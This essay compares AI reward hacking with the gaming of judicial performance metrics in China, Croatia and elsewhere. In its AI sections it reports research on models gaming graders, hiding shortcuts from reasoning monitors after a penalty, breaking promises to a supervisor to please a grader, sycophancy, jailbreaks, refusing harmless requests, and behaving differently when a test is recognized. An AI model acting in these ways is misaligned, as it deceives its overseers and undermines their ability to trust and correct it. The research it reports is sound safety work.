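The TruthfulQA result is encouraging because the questions are chosen for their popular wrong answers, and the labels did not simply reproduce those answers. With a smaller model, the method fell somewhat short of the correct labels. Wen and colleagues also trained a chatbot, based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, with rewards from a grader trained on the method's labels. On average it scored the same as a version trained on high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

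On the Alpaca task, the search almost always ended with the same label on every example if the researchers removed the check for contradictions. Identical labels predict each other perfectly but carry no information about the examples. The researchers also designed a task to make the method fail. They decided that the better of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun, told the model only to pick the better poem, and found that it did no better than guessing. A perfectly coherent set of labels existed, but the model had learned nothing that would lead it to them.

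The accuracy therefore comes from what the model already knows, and agreement brings it out. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains this theoretically by treating the pretrained model, which has learned to predict huge amounts of text, as the standard for how plausible a set of labels is. The search itself uses no labels, but the paper calls the whole pipeline semi-supervised because earlier training supplied that standard.

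### Matching the answer to the plain question

A model can also change its answer for bad reasons. It may agree with a user who believes that 2 + 2 is 5, which researchers call sycophancy. It may refuse a plain request for dangerous instructions but comply when someone disguises the same request, which is called a jailbreak. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, treats both as failures of consistency. The researchers recorded a model's answer to the plain question, then trained it to give that answer when the question came with the user's opinion or a disguise. This is ordinary training on examples, without a score, but the target is again the model's own behavior.

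The training made models better at resisting users' wrong suggestions without lowering their accuracy on general knowledge questions. It had a larger effect on jailbreaks. In one test, disguised harmful requests succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.9 percent of the time, down from 67.8 percent.

The model also refused more harmless requests. The researchers compared this training with a gentler method that matches the model's internal activity on the two versions of a question. They averaged each method's results over two tests.

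| Gemini 2.5 Flash after training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the written answer | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Matching the internal activity | 38.1% | 88.3% |

(The harmless requests were ones that look dangerous, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals.)

This training teaches a model to treat a disguised request as it treats the plain version, so a model that grants a plain harmful request learns to grant the disguised version too. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model can become consistently unsafe this way. To avoid this, they chose to train only on requests that the model had refused when they were plain, which gave them between 830 and 1,330 examples.

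### Penalizing the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch reward hacking. This is easy when a model writes that it will skip the hard part and satisfy the tests. Developers may therefore be tempted to penalize such sentences in training. Google did so by accident when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to a model's written reasoning.

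Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage with the main figures. During training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

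Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the 26 percent rise means it took 126 at the end.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Taken silently | 11 | 46 |

On this reading, the number of silent shortcuts quadrupled, while the number the model mentioned fell by only a tenth. The 61 percent must then reflect the number of words more than the number of shortcuts. For example, a model that used to discuss a shortcut at length might now mention it once. Anyone who monitored the model by counting those words would have reported a great improvement while it was taking more shortcuts.

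In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the number of mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. It is less certain that the penalty caused the additional hacking, because hacking can also grow in ordinary training. Among attempts that took the same shortcut, those that didn't mention it scored higher, so the algorithm would have made them more common even if the model had no intention to hide anything.

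### Habits that score well and pursuit of the score

A model can be trained to score highly without having any notion of a score. In one experiment, researchers trained a game-playing program to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right, and it scored very well until the researchers moved the coin.

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, use "reward-seeking" more narrowly. A reward-seeking model has some representation of its grader and does what it predicts the grader will reward. For example, three models might all write code with double quotation marks, which the grader happens to prefer. One does so because users like them, another because the habit scored well in training, and the third because it has inferred that the grader rewards them. The three behave the same way until something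 changes the third model's representation of the grader.

The researchers changed those beliefs by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards double quotation marks and users who prefer single ones. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The measure is the difference in behavior between the two:

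gap = rate of double marks when the grader likes them and users don't − rate when users like them and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preference. The two had to be put in conflict for the method to work. In early trials that described one preference at a time, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given documents saying that EU law favored a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the style. Once each set of documents described two opposed preferences, the method correctly identified whom three test models had been trained to please.

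Højmark and colleagues then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, or the reverse.

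| Promises broken | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of o3 | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version of o3 | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the 87 percent rate was not much of a change. The 9 percent rate is more striking because it shows that the model could keep its word, and mostly did when it had learned that the grader wanted it to. Each figure comes from about 300 trials, so chance can't explain the 78-point gap. But these results come from particular tests on a model that had not yet had safety training, and the researchers don't claim that the released o3 behaves this way.

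In tests aimed at reward-seeking, the o3 versions mentioned graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions directed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. In at least 7 percent of transcripts, then, the model took such actions without mentioning a grader, so reading its reasoning would have caught only some of them.

Reward hacking and reward-seeking are different, but the first seems to encourage the second. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b moved toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points for a copy trained to cheat on tests.

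The o3 result may not hold for every model. The blogger vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, December 4, 2026). This was one person's course project, and Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning for the tendency to develop. Something specific to o3's training could also have produced the effect.

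### Why reward-seeking might spread

If reward-seeking grows during training, something in the training must favor it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to measure what does. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, splits the change in how common a trait is into the separate training pressures that cause it, similar to the calculation for long answers. They checked it against several kinds of reinforcement learning.

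*Physics of RL*, a post about a simplified mathematical model, argues that more varied training may push models toward reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader wants. Suppose developers run 1,000 rounds of training. If they spread the rounds over 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind is reinforced in up to 100 rounds. If they spread them over 1,000 kinds, it is reinforced in at most one. Reward-seeking helps on every kind of task, so it can be reinforced in up to 1,000 rounds in both cases. For the same amount of computing, more varied training should therefore favor general strategies such as reward-seeking. It should also favor actually doing the task, which works on every kind of task as long as the graders are accurate.

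In the post's model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare, but the rarer it is at first, the more variety it takes. This relationship is nearly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Developers usually vary training to stop an AI model from relying on narrow tricks, as the coin program did. If the post's model is right, that variety also makes a broader trick like reward-seeking more likely, though a simplified model can't show how strong the effect is in a commercial training run.

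### Models that recognize a test

Tests for these tendencies can be unreliable because a model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI notes that this has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Højmark and colleagues used documents to teach their models about a grader's preferences, partly because a capable model might suspect a test if the question itself stated them.

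The researchers give examples of models that recognized such a setup as a test. One chose the users' preference and wrote that it did so because graders would reward that. Another identified the grader's stated preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. Both results would count as good behavior, but at least the first came from the tendency the test was meant to detect. The researchers found no clear sign that models that had learned the preferences from documents doubted them.

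Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Anthropic monitored this activity while training Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the task nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suppressed the internal pattern that corresponds to a grader. The model's behavior changed and its training reward fell.

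## Does the judges' experience carry over to AI scoring?

The judges of Court J and the later versions of o3 both moved toward whatever earned a high score. It is tempting to treat them as two examples of one law and to predict that anyone an AI scores will do the same. That prediction rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The score is a proxy, so it can rise without any improvement in what the scorer cares about.
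2. Something that matters to the scored party depends on the score.
3. The scored party can raise the score more cheaply than by doing better work.
4. An AI scorer leaves such cheap routes open.

Therefore the score will rise faster than the quality of the work.

This argument is close to Goodhart's law, but it spells out conditions that one can check. It concludes only that the gain in the score will overstate the gain in the work. Quality may rise too, so a court that introduced an AI score and got somewhat better judgments would not refute it. The judges' record is evidence for every premise except the one about AI, because no AI scored anyone in Court J.

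### Reading the whole judgment

Unlike the CQAS, which counted cases, a language model can read a whole judgment. It might detect that a judge ignored a witness, which a closure rate could not show, so an AI score may no longer be a proxy.

For some work, a metric can closely measure what matters. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) studied professional tennis after the sport began letting players challenge line calls in 2006. A camera system called Hawk-Eye reconstructs where the ball landed, with a reported average error of 3.6 millimeters for a ball 67 millimeters wide. That is almost exactly what determines whether a line call is correct. Courts have a few questions like this, such as whether a judge missed a deadline or cited a repealed law.

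They have no such check on whether a thief deserved three months or six. A model that reads the whole judgment still has to compare it with something, and the Chinese systems compare it with past judgments. Better reading would help the software detect a thief's motive, but it wouldn't determine how much the motive should affect the sentence. Reading the full text also doesn't stop people from writing differently for a machine. Workers in the caption experiment by Almog and colleagues did this, and their heavier use of outside tools doesn't seem to explain why their captions were lower in quality for their length.

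Consistency is closer to justice than speed is, because equal treatment is part of justice, while a shorter wait at most helps it. But a proxy that is closer to the goal can still do more damage when people work on it directly. To improve a closure rate, a judge can rearrange the calendar, and a creditor may get the same ruling in June instead of August. The judge can hardly improve a consistency score without changing the ruling, as in the theft example, where the judge avoids an alert by adding 1.4 months to a prison sentence.

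Wu and Lin's fieldwork suggests that the Shanghai system reduced arbitrary detention and made sentences more consistent, which would benefit defendants. But the system also lets the prosecutor, the judge and the developer blame one another or the algorithm when a sentence turns out to be wrong, and a consistency score would not measure that loss of accountability.

### Is it only China, or only one court?

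The most detailed evidence on gaming comes from Court J, in a country where superiors can withhold a judge's bonus or block a promotion. If judges adapt only under that kind of pressure, their experience is weak evidence of how an AI score would change behavior in a freer system.

Croatia is a useful test because it is in the European Union and its records cover nearly every civil and commercial suit. In *Deadlines, Judicial Decisions, and Firm Outcomes*, Chen and Nagarathinam analyzed 4.1 million cases that Croatian courts decided between 2010 and 2016. The justice ministry gives each type of case a point value and sets each judge an annual quota, about 165 standard cases for a municipal civil judge. Court presidents check progress every month. A judge who falls behind gets a written warning, and one who repeatedly fails to reach 80 percent of the quota can lose the job.

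Courts closed about 60 percent more cases than usual on the second-to-last working day of the month and about twice as many as usual on the last. This happened every year, at every level of court and in every type of case. Judges also took less time between the final hearing and the decision. Losing parties appealed 4.3 percent of decisions overall, and the rate was about 0.4 percentage points higher for decisions from the last ten days of the month.

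Judges who wanted to raise their count would save easy cases for the deadline. People rarely appeal easy cases, so this choice of cases should have hidden the effect rather than created it. However, an appeal doesn't prove that the judge made an error. Chen and Nagarathinam also estimate that companies sued in these cases earned about a third less profit after a month-end ruling than after an earlier one. That is a very large effect for a rushed judgment, and it may partly reflect differences between the cases that aren't in the records.

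Croatia's system also rewards judges whose decisions survive appeal. It measures quality alongside quantity, as the CQAS did, and the rush still happened.

Croatia can punish its judges too, but the United States can do very little to its federal judges, and they still sped up to stay off the six-month list. Petkun found a larger effect among younger, non-white and female judges. The tennis officials had even less at stake, but their calls also changed. Tennis authorities didn't use Hawk-Eye's data to evaluate them in the first couple of years, so the only consequence they faced was a large screen showing the crowd that they had been wrong.

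Mild stakes are therefore enough to change behavior, in several countries and under different political systems. China's deviation alerts could have a similar effect even though they carry no known points, because a judge must explain any departure to the court's leaders.

The alerts also take time, which is scarce because courts still count how many cases judges handle. South China Morning Post's *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* reports that the city's intermediate court credits an AI system covering 85 steps in litigation for the speedup. The court announced that each judge handled 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than the year before and about three per working day. At that pace, a judge who has to justify a lenient sentence in writing loses time that the court would rather they spend on the next case.

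The judges in Croatia, Spain and the United States were responding to deadlines and quotas, not AI scores, and they mostly changed when they ruled. The prediction that an AI score will change what judges decide rests on theory and on smaller studies, such as the bail experiments.

### Forty hours, one bonus

Judges care about good decisions, so they won't necessarily use an easy way to raise a score. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when people will. Earlier models mostly described a worker with one task, where incentive pay encouraged harder work and its main drawback was the risk to the worker. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the worker several tasks, so that pay also affected how the worker divided attention among them. Their main example was a proposal to pay teachers according to test scores. Critics feared that teachers would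 drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

In the simplest version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, workers are happy to work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and don't mind how they divide them between tasks. Suppose a judge is happy to work 40 hours a week, and the court asks for 30 hours of reasoning and 10 of matching, which means bringing decisions into line with what the AI system expects. The court can measure the matching but not the reasoning. If it pays a bonus of one dollar for each hour of matching, the judge earns nothing extra for reasoning and so spends all 40 hours on matching. A larger bonus would have the same effect. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that if the unmeasured task is essential, as reasoning surely is, a fixed wage is better than any bonus in this situation, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

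Real judges are not indifferent, and most would rather reason well. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general formula amounts to

best bonus = value of an hour of matching − (hours of reasoning it displaces × value of an hour of reasoning)

If the worker does mind risk, the best bonus is smaller, and it shrinks further as the measurement gets noisier.

Suppose an hour of reasoning is always worth $20 to the public. Matching helps because comparing a case with similar ones catches mistakes, but the value of one more hour starts at $50 and falls by $2 for each hour already spent. The judge dislikes giving up reasoning and needs $10 to give up the tenth hour, $20 to give up the twentieth, and so on. A bonus of $10 for each hour of matching therefore leads the judge to spend 10 hours on it.

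| Bonus per hour of matching | Hours matching | Hours reasoning | Value of the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 40 | $800 |
| $10 | 10 | 30 | $1,000 |
| $20 | 20 | 20 | $1,000 |
| $30 | 30 | 10 | $800 |
| $40 | 40 | 0 | $400 |

A $10 bonus improves the decisions. Doubling it to $20 doubles the score but doesn't make the decisions more valuable. With a $40 bonus, the score is four times as high as with $10, but the decisions are worth half as much as with no bonus.

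The best bonus is $10 if the judge's reluctance also counts as a cost. At that bonus, another hour of matching is worth 50 − 2 × 10 = $30 and displaces an hour of reasoning worth $20, so the formula gives 30 − 1 × 20 = $10. A smaller bonus does better whenever the current one is larger than this difference. If an hour of reasoning were worth $50 or more, the best bonus would be zero.

The result depends on the two tasks competing. If looking up similar cases also made a judge's reasoning quicker or better, matching would displace less reasoning, or even add to it. The best bonus under Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula would then be stronger. Looking up cases may help new judges in this way, since they were more willing than experienced ones to learn from the early search tools in China.

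Copying a number from a screen takes a judge seconds and leaves all 40 hours for reasoning. The two tasks still compete when the reasoning leads to a different sentence, because the judge can give only one. A judge who expects to give 4.4 months whatever the file says has little reason to spend an afternoon on the file.

The dollar values are invented, and no court knows the real ones. A court therefore can't use the model to decide how strong its incentives should be, but can use it to identify what information it needs. Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. For example, a court could ask an assistant to find similar cases, score the assistant on their relevance, and pay the judge a fixed salary to decide.

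### Updating a scorer that people have gamed

The SPC took years to replace the closure rate and then brought it back, whereas a developer can retrain a model in days. An AI scorer would probably also block many of the methods that Court J's judges used. For example, software that reads case files could flag a form that cites mediation when the file contains no record of talks, or a batch of identical heating claims filed in one week.

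This is the best reason to think that AI scoring will go better than the CQAS did, and it holds for gaming that leaves evidence. But conformity leaves hardly any, so nobody knows that the scorer needs correcting, and retraining can make the problem worse, as in the theft example.

Even an accurate scorer can change which mistakes people make. In tennis, a mistaken "in" call is easy to correct because play continues, and reversing the call usually just awards the point. A mistaken "out" call stops the rally. If Hawk-Eye then shows that the ball was in, the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. Officials therefore had a reason to prefer mistaken "in" calls.

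Almog and colleagues compared 109 men's tennis matches from before players could challenge calls with 589 from afterward. Hawk-Eye recorded the ball in both periods. Among balls that landed up to 20 millimeters outside the line, the share that officials wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points once players could challenge. Among balls that landed up to 20 millimeters inside the line, the share wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points. Tournaments didn't adopt the challenge system at random, so other differences may have contributed. The shift is also less precisely estimated when the comparison covers only events that appear in both periods.

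The officials did not become careless, although the machine would have caught many of their mistakes. For balls within 100 millimeters of the line, the error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference small enough to be chance. On this evidence, the conclusion that scores rise more than quality does not hold for tennis, as expected, since the score there is hardly a proxy. The mix of errors did change. Almog and colleagues calculate that the new mix makes the system worth about a third more if the two mistakes are equally bad, but less if a wrong "in" call is more than about four times as bad as a wrong "out" call.

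Deviation alerts give judges a similar choice, because unexpected leniency sets off an alert and overlooking the sick child does not. A judge who is unsure about the facts has a reason to risk the mistake that sets off no alert. That mistake would mean more prison time for the defendant, so the balance between the two errors matters far more than it does in tennis.

### Trials on camera

The best evidence against a pessimistic reading of the judges' record comes from China itself. The SPC launched a website for broadcasting trials in September 2016, and all the country's courts had connected to it by the end of 2017. *Women in the Courtroom*, by Chen, Chen and Yang, uses 6.4 million civil judgments from 2014 to 2018 to test whether the broadcasts changed how judges treated women.

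The study measured success by the share of legal costs that the court made the defendant pay, which follows how much of the claim the judge accepted. Before the reform, in cases with one plaintiff and one defendant, women who sued did 5.3 percentage points worse than men in similar cases. The gap shrank as courts broadcast more trials. Broadcasting 10 percent of cases, roughly the average, instead of none narrowed it by about 0.54 points, or a tenth. A second method, which predicted each court's broadcasting partly from that of its neighbors, put the reduction at about 0.9 points.

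The judges also changed how they worked. Before the reform, their accounts of the facts reflected women's versions of events less than men's, and this gap narrowed afterward. They cited more articles of law, mainly in cases brought by women, and used less standard wording. These changes were small. At the average level of broadcasting, judges cited an estimated 0.03 or so more articles per judgment in women's cases, where the average was 9.5.

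Litigants may also have behaved differently on camera. In cases where no litigants came to court, the effect in the main sample was about half as large but still clear, so at least part of the change came from the judges.

Chinese higher courts typically set quotas for how many trials a local court should broadcast and counted the result in the court's evaluation. Division heads then chose which trials to broadcast, and their choices weren't random. Chen and colleagues suspected that the heads might pick simple cases, so they compared courts' overall shares of broadcast cases instead of individual trials. The quota was open to the same kind of selection as the closure rate, but the improvement was in how judges treated the women in front of them, which nobody scored.

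Observation probably helped for two reasons. The easiest way for a judge to look attentive on camera is to pay attention, so judges had little to gain from gaming. Judges also could not learn from the camera which outcome the audience expected, so they had no number to move toward. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the broadcasts made visible some of the work that the courts' metrics had left out.

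Chen and colleagues add that broadcasts reduce bias only if the disadvantaged group is visible and the bias comes from the judge's preferences. A camera wouldn't reveal, for example, that one party was secretly a friend of the judge. They also think broadcasts had a stronger effect because Chinese judges are young, averaging 39, and need good appraisals to rise through twelve ranks. The power of superiors may therefore have made the cameras useful, even though it made the CQAS harmful.

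An AI system that checks whether a judge responded to each party's main argument is closer to the camera, though a judge could still satisfy it with a line of boilerplate for each argument. A system that compares the judge's sentence with a predicted one is closer to the CQAS. No one has compared the two kinds of system in a court.

### When an algorithm chooses the judge

Courts also use AI to manage judges without scoring them. In a preliminary draft, *Algorithm as Manager*, Zuo (2025) studied what happened when Chinese courts stopped letting division heads assign cases. Between 2014 and 2020, eight provinces switched to random assignment and eighteen to machine-learning systems that match cases to judges. Zuo used 66 million case documents to compare provinces that had switched with those that had not yet switched.

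Random assignment slightly lowered a combined measure of cases finished, appeals and reversals, by 0.054 standard deviations. It also lowered a measure of effort, based on the length of judgments and the laws they cited, by 0.114 standard deviations. Experienced judges had been more likely to get complicated cases, and random assignment ended that. Neither measure changed significantly under the machine-learning systems, which kept some of the old pattern.

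This is evidence that courts can give an algorithm a large role without disturbing how judges work, at least by these measures. It doesn't directly show what happens when an algorithm assesses judges. Zuo's performance measure also uses the same proxies that Chinese courts used to score judges, so a change in how judges decided cases might not appear in it.

The finding does matter for one kind of score, which compares each judge's average sentence with those of colleagues. That comparison requires cases to be assigned at random. In 18 of the 26 provinces Zuo studied, a system tends to give harder cases to more experienced judges. Those judges could look like outliers because of their cases, and correcting for this would require a measure of case difficulty, which would be another proxy.

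### How scoring a model differs from scoring a judge

The judges' record is a weaker guide when the scored party is an AI model, because a judge who stops the clock has a motive, such as a bonus or the wish to stay off a list, while a model in training can adapt without one. The economic argument still applies, because it depends on effort moving toward what is rewarded, not on what the worker feels. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to AI on this basis and treats the model as the party that optimizes.

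One part of the theory transfers less well to AI models. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some good work without incentive pay, and a judge's professional pride can sustain reasoning that no score rewards. A model may keep good habits from its earlier training, but the reward does nothing to preserve a habit that lowers its score. Models are therefore probably at greater risk than judges of losing good habits that aren't scored.

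Models have fewer ways than judges to choose their cases. Chinese courts turned away claims after October, and judges sent doubtful cases to the adjudication committee or settled them, which meant nobody could appeal. Developers choose a model's tasks, and it can't put off the hard ones until January, but it can decline to answer. If a grader punishes wrong answers but not refusals, training will favor refusing difficult questions, much as judges settled doubtful cases.

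Judges also have more ways to respond to scoring because they remember earlier cases. After a public reversal, the tennis officials shifted their next close calls away from the mistake they had just made, and a Spanish judge could hold back a nearly finished case until the next bonus period. A model usually starts each training task with no memory of the previous one, so it can't save work for later. A bad score affects it through a small change in its parameters. An AI agent that keeps notes between tasks would be more like a judge.

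Tricks for raising a score also spread differently among AI models than among judges. When Court J's leaders noticed that mediation scored higher than withdrawal, they had to persuade each judge to act on it, and some may have ignored them. When training teaches a model a shortcut, every copy of the model has it. A developer who fixes the model also fixes every copy at once. But if another copy of the same model does the grading, the two are likely to share blind spots, whereas a trial judge and an appeal judge are at least different people.

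Developers can also go back to an earlier version of a model or train two copies that differ only in the score, whereas a court can't restore a judge's habits from before the CQAS or find an identical judge who never worked under it. But retraining can remove the visible sign of a shortcut and leave the shortcut in place, as in Google's accident.

The biggest difference between models and judges is that models are easier to inspect, which helps the scorer. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* calls the structure of an AI model's performance metric "uniquely transparent". A developer can read the grader's code or test it on thousands of examples to find what it overlooks. The developer can then give the model the same task a thousand times, change one detail and count the differences, as Højmark and colleagues did with promises to a supervisor. The people who studied Court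 J had only one year of the court's newsletters as evidence.

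## Removing rankings and penalties from a score

A scorer who finds that people are gaming a metric has options besides inventing a better one. Suppose a city ranks its courts by reversal rate, and one court has a rate of 2 percent while the others are near 1. The city could drop the metric, but its officials would then have to read judgments to assess the court. It could keep calculating the rate but attach no bonus, promotion or public shame to it. It could replace the ranking with an acceptable range, such as anything up to 3 percent, so that the court would gain nothing by going from 2 to 1. Or it could keep the ranking and check it against something the court's judges can't influence, such as how judges from another province would have decided a sample of the same cases.

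Since 2014, China's courts and prosecutors have dropped some metrics, declared that others would have no consequences, and set acceptable ranges for others. Dropping a metric or its consequences removes the reason to game it. Setting an acceptable range removes that reason only for courts already within it. An independent check doesn't remove the reason, but it lets the scorer notice when the score no longer reflects the work. All of this concerned ordinary statistics, so what it implies for AI scores is an inference.

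### Rankings go, deadlines stay

The SPC ended the CQAS even though the national score had mostly been rising. The score went from 82.92 in 2007 to 87.26 in 2010, according to figures that Fan Chuanming cites, and kept improving until a slight dip in 2014. *Supreme People's Court overhauls judicial performance indicators*, a post on the specialist blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, reports that the SPC acted on its own fieldwork and on criticism from lower courts, legislators, academics and lawyers.

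In late December 2014 the SPC's Party committee cancelled the rankings of courts and told courts to treat most targets as reference data for analyzing their work. It made an exception for legally required targets on finishing cases. This was a large exception because the six-month limit for an ordinary civil case is set by statute, so a court president could obey the decision in full and still press judges about their oldest files.

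He Fan, a judge in the SPC's research office, welcomed the decision but wrote at the time that some local leaders were still pushing judges to work overtime to resolve cases. Judges interviewed years later described the same pressure, which now came from the restored closure rate and on-screen deadline reminders. These accounts come from one blogger and about ten judges, so they show that the pressure survived in some courts but don't show how many.

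Some courts set internal deadlines shorter than the legal ones. Fan Chuanming cites a 2021 study by Zheng Tao of courts that allowed judges two thirds of the legal period for the standard procedure, or four months instead of six, and half for the simplified one. Others required judges to close a certain share of civil cases within a month. Judges responded in familiar ways, such as having the parties sign a consent to mediation on the day they filed, which gave the judges a reason to pause the deadline later. Gu Peidong made the complaint about "judicial GDP" after the reforms too, so case totals evidently still mattered.

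### From weights to ranges

In November 2021 the SPC changed the indicators themselves, issuing opinions that set different criteria for evaluating judges at each level of court, as China Justice Observer's *SPC Improves Performance Evaluation of Judges* (2021) explains. Basic courts were to emphasize finding the facts and resolving the dispute, intermediate courts the accuracy of their final rulings, and high courts correcting legal errors and keeping legal standards uniform. This addressed the unfairness of applying the same criteria to every court, but it did not remove the penalties. Under several documents, including the 2021 opinions, a judge with a poor appraisal can lose the annual bonus, credit toward promotion, or the post itself.

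In 2023 the SPC piloted a new national set of 26 indicators, which it formally adopted for 2024. They measured many of the same things as the CQAS, including reversals, the share of cases finished on time, extensions and cases per judge, but they had no weights and so produced no total score. Twenty had a "reasonable range" instead.

The case ratio, the number of separate proceedings a dispute goes through before it is over, shows how a range works. A lawsuit that ends with the first judgment counts as one, and a lawsuit followed by an appeal and a separate enforcement case counts as three. The 2024 version set a range of 1.41 to 1.54. If a court has 1,000 disputes and a ratio of 1.55, ten fewer appeals lower the ratio to 1.54 and bring the court inside the range. A court with a ratio of 1.50 is inside the range with or without those ten appeals. Under a ranking, both courts would have had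 a reason to talk the ten losing parties out of appealing.

So a range should take pressure off most courts and concentrate it on those just outside the range, much as Spain's bonus line did with its judges. That holds only if courts treat every ratio in the range as equally good, and at least one court did not. Fan Chuanming studied a basic court that set itself a ratio of 1.42 for 2023, almost at the strict end of the range that the SPC formally adopted for 2024. The court's managers split this into three targets for each judge: the share of parties who accepted the first judgment, the share who applied to reopen a case, and the share of losing parties who paid without enforcement. Judges who missed their targets lost points in the annual appraisal and could not receive awards.

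Even when nobody ranks anyone, a small safety margin at each level can leave judges with a target near the best value in the range. Suppose a province wants to be sure of staying below 1.54 and tells its cities to reach 1.50. Each city then sets its courts a target of 1.46, and a careful court president tells the judges to reach 1.42. Chinese officials call this habit of adding a margin at each level layer-by-layer intensification.

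Fan Chuanming interviewed court presidents, division heads and managers between October 2023 and July 2024, under the new system. One manager said that judges were already chasing the figures to get a better ranking, so this was no longer just a risk. An earlier reform document had ordered courts to abolish all rankings.

### What changed in 2024

In its July review of the first half of 2024, the SPC reported that 23 of the 26 indicators had improved on the previous year (*SPC holds consultation meeting on judicial adjudication data analysis for H1*, 2024). The national averages for all 20 indicators with ranges were within those ranges, and the number of new cases was growing much more slowly.

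An official Fan Chuanming interviewed said instead that courts had produced the figures by controlling which cases they filed. The SPC seems to have had doubts too. At the same July meeting, its president, Zhang Jun, warned courts against manipulating case registration and called for cross-checks and random sampling to find inaccurate data and rushed closures.

A revision followed later in the year. According to Bao, it cut the number of indicators and ended rankings between courts in response to documented distortions, including "mere data-ism" and layer-by-layer intensification. The SPC's published summaries are consistent with this account but do not fully confirm it. At a meeting on October 8, Zhang told courts to reject "solely focusing on data", but the summary of that meeting, *SPC targets improvement through data analysis* (2024), does not include a shorter list of indicators or an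 end to rankings.

Later figures also suggest that fewer indicators have benchmarks. Hunan Daily (2025) reported that Hunan's courts had 18 indicators for 2024, all within their ranges or better. In October 2025, *SPC reviews judicial data for first three quarters* (2025) reported that five of the indicators with benchmarks were better than expected and seven were within their ranges. If those twelve were all the indicators with benchmarks, the number had fallen from twenty in a little over a year.

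The SPC still treats a figure beyond the good end of a range as a success. It could have treated figures beyond either end as a warning, since a court with hardly any appeals may be deciding very well or may be pressuring people not to appeal. The SPC's March 2026 work report presents the national case ratio for 2025 as an achievement. The ratio fell by 0.07 to 1.37, which is below the range set for 2024. A court president who read that would probably aim for a low ratio. The same report lists the SPC's system for evaluating judicial fairness among the things that still need improvement.

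Ending official rankings also does little to stop unofficial ones. The SPC is moving all courts onto one national platform, where managers can pull trial data in real time and chart it with a click. Fan Chuanming describes a court whose own platform shows its indicators by division, team and judge and marks those that miss their targets in a different color, a display that judges can easily read as a ranking.

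The work report also credits the national platform with better results because parties in eight pilot areas that had used it for more than six months appealed and applied to reopen cases less often than the national average. But the SPC doesn't report how those areas compared with the average before they joined, and appeals are among the figures that courts have learned to manage.

### Prosecutors drop the index

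China's Supreme People's Procuratorate (SPP), which heads the prosecution service, went further and stopped using its index of case quality altogether in 2024. It also abolished assessments that it considered unnecessary or unreasonable, according to *Annual Report on the Rule of Law in China released* (2025). It had already cut the indicators from 46 to 38 that January, and the items that it scored and reported to local offices from 14 to 6. *SPP streamlines case quality evaluation indicators for procuratorial organs* (2024) gives the aim of those cuts as keeping prosecutors from being trapped by data.

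Quality inspections of finished cases replaced the index. The SPP issued provisional rules for these inspections in February 2025 and a further version around January 2026, which it announced in *SPP issues guidelines for case quality inspection and review* (2026). According to a prosecutors' newspaper in February 2025, prosecutors would still use statistics to study trends and guide work, but the main ways to maintain quality would be inspections and discipline for those responsible for bad cases.

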